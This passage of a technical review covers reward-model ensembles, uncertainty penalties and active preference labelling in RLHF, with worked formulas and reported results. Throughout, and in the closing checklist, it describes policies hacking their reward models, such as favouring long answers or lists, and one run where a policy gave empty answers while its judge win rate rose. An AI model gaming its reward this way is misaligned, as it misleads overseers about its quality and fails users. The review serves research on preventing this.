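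The same distinction explains much of the difference between the two 2023 conclusions. Coste and colleagues wrote that cautious rules "practically eliminate" overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The random label flips in Coste and colleagues' experiments add errors that may differ between members, and ensembles are good at cancelling such errors. If their gold model overvalued lists as the proxies did, more lists would have raised the gold score, and the shared error would not have shown up. Eisenstein and colleagues had more chances to find shared errors because they used real human preferences, trained each policy roughly to convergence and examined the text itself. Both papers found that ensembles usually beat single models, but they disagree about how much of the problem remains.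 On that question, the evidence from human data deserves more weight.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one principle. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can give each member's score equal probability. Now imagine an opponent who replaces p with another distribution, Q, to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who must pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

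minimum over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight to the low rewards. When β is very large, the penalty for shifting weight is so high that the probabilities barely change, and the formula gives nearly the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, all the weight moves to the lowest reward, and the formula approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

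Five scores are not a normal distribution, and the approximation can go badly wrong. For answer A, with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2:

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty produces a reward of −18, although no ensemble member scored the answer below −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that this is excessive, but still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the finer shape of the distribution.

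Their proposal also removes the need to tune λ, because it uses the same β for the opponent and for the KL penalty on the policy. This would have made the penalty on variance much larger in Coste and colleagues' experiments. A KL weight of 0.01 implies λ = 50, while Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.1 in the training runs where they tracked variance. At λ = 50, a standard deviation of only 0.2 between the ensemble's members would lower an answer's reward by two points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights could differ, and suspect that tuning λ partly corrects for variance estimates that are too large or too small.

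Without that correction, the ensemble's variance has to match the reward model's real uncertainty in size as well as in rank. Sampling error alone makes this difficult, because a variance estimated from five normally distributed scores has a standard error of about 71% of its value. The variance also omits errors that the models share. For answer C, the exact formula gives a reward between 2.4 and 2.5 at every β. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is unknown whether the formula would outperform a tuned penalty.

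### Cheaper estimates in policy training

Keeping several full reward models loaded during reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead put three linear output layers on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores. When a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored the resulting policy, it did about as well as one trained against three separate reward models, and better than one trained against a single model. This is encouraging for saving memory, but the three separate models were a modest benchmark. They also began from one pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a pretrained model already gives up much of the possible benefit of using several.

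Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, later compared methods using larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each method's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
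| Single model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Probabilistic model | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline by about 250 steps but hardly changed the peak. Sun and colleagues' own method, which uses a single network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each reward, gave the best result. The method treats an answer as uncertain if its reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of other answers, and subtracts ten times the average overlap from the answer's mean reward.

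The win rate is good evidence for this penalty, but overlap is an odd measure of uncertainty. An answer with a very high mean overlaps with almost no others, so it counts as more certain than an ordinary answer with the same standard deviation. Exploits also tend to have very high scores. The penalty may therefore work partly by changing the shape of the reward, and it would be risky to use it to identify where the model is wrong.

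Other recent methods act on the policy update instead of the reward. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference, which standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, is the answer's advantage. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

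Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20. Because the outlier raises the average to 9, the good answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one an advantage of +1.66. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, and they convert the width of the range into a noise variance nᵢ². They estimate the real variance between the answers, s², by subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the scores. The new advantage is

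s² / (s² + nᵢ²) × (rᵢ − group average) / s

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for each of the others. The bad answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the outlier still raises the average it is compared with. The update would reward the bad answer less but also punish the good one slightly more.

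Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments cover only fixed datasets. Their method's mean squared errors were 0.387 on HelpSteer, 0.383 on UltraFeedback and 0.013 on PKU-SafeRLHF, lower than those of the ensemble and dropout. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the training distribution.

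Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies. Their method needs only one reward model and none of its training data. For each answer, it calculates how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to change the sign of the advantage:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features

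It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε = 0.1, an answer with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with Δ = 0.1 has no effect on the update. With a gold model as judge, this method had the highest win rate in most settings on Reddit summaries and general instructions, ahead of Coste and colleagues' variance penalty.

The measure Δ also has a weakness, because it depends only on the direction in which an answer's features differ from the average, not on how far they differ. The final layer is linear, so an answer whose features lie twice as far from the average in the same direction has twice the advantage but the same Δ. If the reward model has learned to reward length, a summary that differs from the others mainly in being much longer can keep nearly all of its advantage.

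## Choosing which comparisons people should label

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. found that ensembles helped restrain policy training, but Gleave and Irving saw no benefit from using one to choose which comparisons to label. This is probably partly because the two tasks require different things of an ensemble, though none of these studies tested the same ensemble on both tasks.

A policy can benefit from an ensemble even if the members' disagreement is uninformative, because averaging their scores cancels some of their errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the plain mean, which ignores disagreement, did about as well as the cautious rules. But label selection depends on how well disagreement ranks the unlabelled pairs, and averaging does not improve that ranking.

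The ranking also has to make fairly fine distinctions between pairs. The best correlation that Gleave and Irving found between variance and error was 0.36. If both were roughly normally distributed, the highest-variance pair out of 16 would have an error about 0.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for a perfect ranking. Even when the chosen pair has a large error, its label is only worth collecting if it also corrects the model's predictions for other pairs.

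Selecting comparisons by variance also tends to miss errors that all the members share. If every member overvalues lists, they all predict that people will prefer the list, so their variance is low and the comparisons that would reveal the mistake go to the bottom of the ranking. Random selection would still include some of them. About 8% of the answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant data were lists, so about 15% of randomly paired answers would include at least one list.

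### Selecting from a fixed pool

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same Reddit and news summaries as Gleave and Irving. Their method, BAL-PM, selects comparisons that are both uncertain and different from those already chosen. It runs a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model over the data once and trains an ensemble of small networks on the output. In each round, it takes 320 comparisons from the whole pool, adds their labels and retrains the small networks from scratch.

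Each comparison's score is U + βN. The first term measures epistemic uncertainty:

U = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the first summary. For members that output 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the entropy H of the average is 0.69 and the average entropy is 0.40, so U is 0.29. If all five output 0.5, U is zero.

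The second term measures how new the prompt is:

N = log D − ψ(m + 1)

D is proportional to the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour in the data, and m is the number of chosen prompts within that distance. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. With β = 0.01, the value Melo and colleagues used, one chosen neighbour lowers a comparison's score by 0.01 and ten lower it by about 0.03.

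BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict the Reddit preferences equally well, and 68% fewer for the news articles, which were not in the pool. A model trained on 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM matched one trained on all 92,858.

When Melo and colleagues selected comparisons on disagreement alone, they again found no gain on the Reddit data, even with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, so the larger language model does not explain the improvement over the earlier null result. Selecting on disagreement kept choosing the same prompts. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven comparisons for each, and about 30% of a typical batch repeated a prompt. The uncertainty scores stay fixed while a batch is being filled, so the method cannot account for how labeling one comparison makes labeling a similar one less useful.

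Repetition probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result than of Melo and colleagues'. Gleave and Irving picked one comparison from every 16 random candidates, while Melo and colleagues' disagreement rule picked about one in 290 from the whole pool, which concentrates the choices much more. Gleave and Irving also stopped at 4,096 labels and measured accuracy, which doesn't depend on how confident a correct prediction is.

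Uncertainty still contributed to BAL-PM's success, because selecting comparisons by novelty alone did worse than combining novelty with uncertainty. Using total uncertainty instead of epistemic uncertainty also did much worse, which supports separating epistemic uncertainty from noise.

These savings, however, do not count the 33,083 labelled comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training the small networks, which is more than the 24,000 that BAL-PM selected. Random selection used the same labels for this purpose, so the rules were tested fairly against each other, but a team starting with no labels can expect a smaller saving. Melo and colleagues also did not train a policy on the resulting reward model.

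The novelty term can select comparisons on which the whole ensemble agrees, but it depends only on the prompt, so it would miss an unusual kind of answer to a familiar question. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, look for confident errors more directly. Their model answers each maths or science problem several times, and an annotator checks the problems on which its answers vary most. They also reserve part of the labelling budget for problems whose answers agree but which are far from any example the annotator has confirmed, as measured in the model's internal representation.

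On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6% in four rounds, compared with 34.6% for random selection. The method also trained the model on its own consistent answers and on new problems it wrote, so these figures do not isolate the value of checking confident answers.

### Generating new pairs

A fixed pool limits the algorithm to comparisons that somebody has already put together. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, instead wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a selection rule chose two of them to compare. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks on top of the frozen Gemini Nano. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, simulated the labellers.

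They tested two rules that use the ensemble:

- Infomax applies Gleave and Irving's maximum-variance rule, picking the two answers on which the members disagree most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a random member and takes its favourite answer, then draws members again until one has a different favourite.

Suppose two members score four answers as follows:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
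| A | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| C | −3 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −3 |

Infomax compares C with D, because one member gives C a 12% chance of winning and the other gives it an 88% chance. Yet both members already score C and D much lower than A and B. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, the two candidates for the best answer.

To evaluate each rule, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the trained reward model to choose the best of 100 answers, then used the simulator to compare that answer with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality achieved with 30,000 randomly sampled pairs. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it used labels on answers that were already unlikely to be the best.

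Label noise alone therefore does not prevent selection from working. The simulator gave the same label twice only about 62% of the time, so it was noisier than Ouyang and colleagues' labellers. But the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and people may not.

The best rule depends on what the reward model is for. Best-of-n sampling needs to know which answer is best, so detailed knowledge of bad answers has little value. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a different goal, predicting the preferred answer in every pair. Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

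w − |d|

where d is the estimated difference in reward and w is the margin of error on it. A pair with d = 3 and w = 2 scores −1, because the first answer is better anywhere in the range from 1 to 5. A pair with d = 0.2 and w = 0.5 scores 0.3, since either answer could be better. A rule based on width alone would choose the first pair.

The advantage can be large in theory. If 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a true difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1, Zhao and Jun's bounds imply about 50 times fewer labels than a rule based on width alone, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But settling every near-tie may be a poor use of labels, because a policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse answer. At a difference of 0.1, people choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 labels to distinguish this reliably from an even split.

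### Training once or updating continually

In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, the language model that wrote the answers stayed fixed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated it as labels arrived. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four procedures:

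- Offline RLHF collects every label on the starting model's answers, then trains the reward model and the policy.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, with new answers from the latest policy.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels and compares two random answers out of 16.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 labels, but it uses uncertainty to choose the two answers.

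The last procedure attaches 100 small networks to the reward model. Each is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one, which keeps their predictions varied where there is little data. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm again picks the pair with the highest variance.

This procedure matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. The tenfold saving comes from the whole procedure, including the continual updates, which keep the comparisons focused on answers that the current policy gives. These updates also required a fix, because earlier online methods deteriorated sharply after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

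Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration isolates the value of uncertainty much better. The two methods' reward models also differ in their final layers, but the more complex layers did not help the other procedures. Asghari and colleagues conclude that continual updating and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains, though the tenfold figure does not show how much each contributed.

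Some of the benefit may come from avoiding pairs of answers that mean the same thing. In one example, a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would reveal almost nothing about which sentiment people think is correct. The algorithm selected these pairs before it had seen any labels, when the small networks still had random weights, so their disagreement could reflect only how differently the language model represented the answers. A rule that avoids pairing answers with the same meaning, and needs less computation, might capture part of the gain.

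Continual updating may also explain why maximum variance worked well here but fell behind in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments. As the policy improves, bad answers become rarer among the candidates, so the rule is less likely to waste labels on them.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels matching a billion offline labels. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

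win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately to each procedure. The experiments used at most 200,000 labels, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. A small error in either exponent b would change the projected saving enormously.

Even the tenfold result needs to be tested with people. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would have counted as an improvement. Human labelling would also be slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, or 13 days at an hour per round.

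### Whether selection is worth its cost

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit in a different online setting. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, on policies with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels.

Their selection rule first chose the prompts for which the policy's answers had the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x). It then chose the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. DPO derives this reward from how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the starting model.

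Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. The gap was sometimes large: when GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, a Qwen policy reached a win rate of 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with selected ones. Each training cycle also took longer with selected pairs, at 181 seconds compared with 9 for random ones.

The extra computing time matters most when labeling is quick. If a person takes five minutes to label a comparison, as Gleave and Irving assumed, avoiding one comparison would save more time than the extra 172 seconds of computing takes. But in these experiments, the rule did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed.

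Selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. In the harmlessness task, with a safety reward model called Beaver as the judge, the small Gemma-2B policy lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random pairs but almost nothing with selected pairs. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points over three seeds, so the average reflects occasional severe failures. The protection was not consistent. On general instructions with another judge, a Llama policy lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

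These results are evidence against this particular rule, but they provide little evidence about ensemble disagreement, which Oh and colleagues did not test. High policy entropy can mean there are many good ways to answer, as with a request for a poem. The entropy estimate also tends to be higher for long answers, because the probability of a text falls with every added word. A large reward difference often means the model already has a clear preference, so the second step may favour pairs from which the model has little left to learn.

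Oh and colleagues suggest that random selection did well because pairs from the current policy are already informative and because pretrained models need little further guidance. Random pairs from the current policy are therefore an important baseline. But random selection will not always do as well if Asghari and colleagues' gains over the same kind of baseline hold up with human labels.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

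An uncertainty estimate can also decide when to consult a better but more expensive judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during policy training. Their reward model takes two answers together and predicts the difference in quality, which avoids the arbitrary constant in separate rewards. It also calculates

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where φ represents the pair and Σ is small in directions that the training data cover well. If u is below a threshold, training uses the reward model's prediction. Otherwise, a language model that reasons before answering decides which answer is better or declares a tie. The algorithm averages each answer's differences from the others to obtain its advantage.

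Sending uncertain pairs to the judge gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending the same number of random pairs. A judge could improve accuracy substantially on difficult cases. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors despite differences in style, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a leading reward model.

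Choosing which comparisons to send to a judge is easier than choosing which to label for training, because the judge's verdict is useful even if it teaches the reward model nothing about other pairs. A rough ranking by uncertainty may be enough. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, accuracy ranged from 59% on the highest-variance tenth of comparisons to 92% on the lowest. A judge that was right 80% of the time on both groups would raise accuracy on the highest-variance tenth but lower it on the lowest-variance tenth.

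The reward model's uncertainty still has to be high where its judgements are likely to be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training directly on the target judgements encourages calibrated uncertainty, but that general-purpose language models report their uncertainty unreliably. Calibration on the training data also doesn't guarantee calibration on the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces. If the reward model is confident in a wrong judgement, the comparison is never sent to the stronger judge, which may also have biases of its own.

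### How to run a fair trial

A team considering active selection can test it on its own task:

1. Decide what the reward model is for. If it will train a policy, measure the quality of that policy's answers as well as accuracy on held-out pairs.
2. Compare the rule with random selection, using the same candidate answers, number of labels and update schedule. Add a second random baseline that avoids repeated prompts and answers with the same meaning, to see whether uncertainty adds anything to simple variety.
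3. Count all the labels, including those used to tune the rule or decide when to stop training.
4. Run several seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, five independent runs of each rule give a standard error of 0.63 points for the difference. A gain of less than about 1.3 points could then easily be chance.
5. Test on human labels for randomly chosen comparisons that neither rule used in training. Include answers from the trained policies, and check their general abilities separately. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the policy ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate with the training judge rose above 70%.
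6. Add the cost of generating and scoring candidates, and of waiting for labels between updates, to the cost of labelling. Then compare what each rule costs to reach the same quality.
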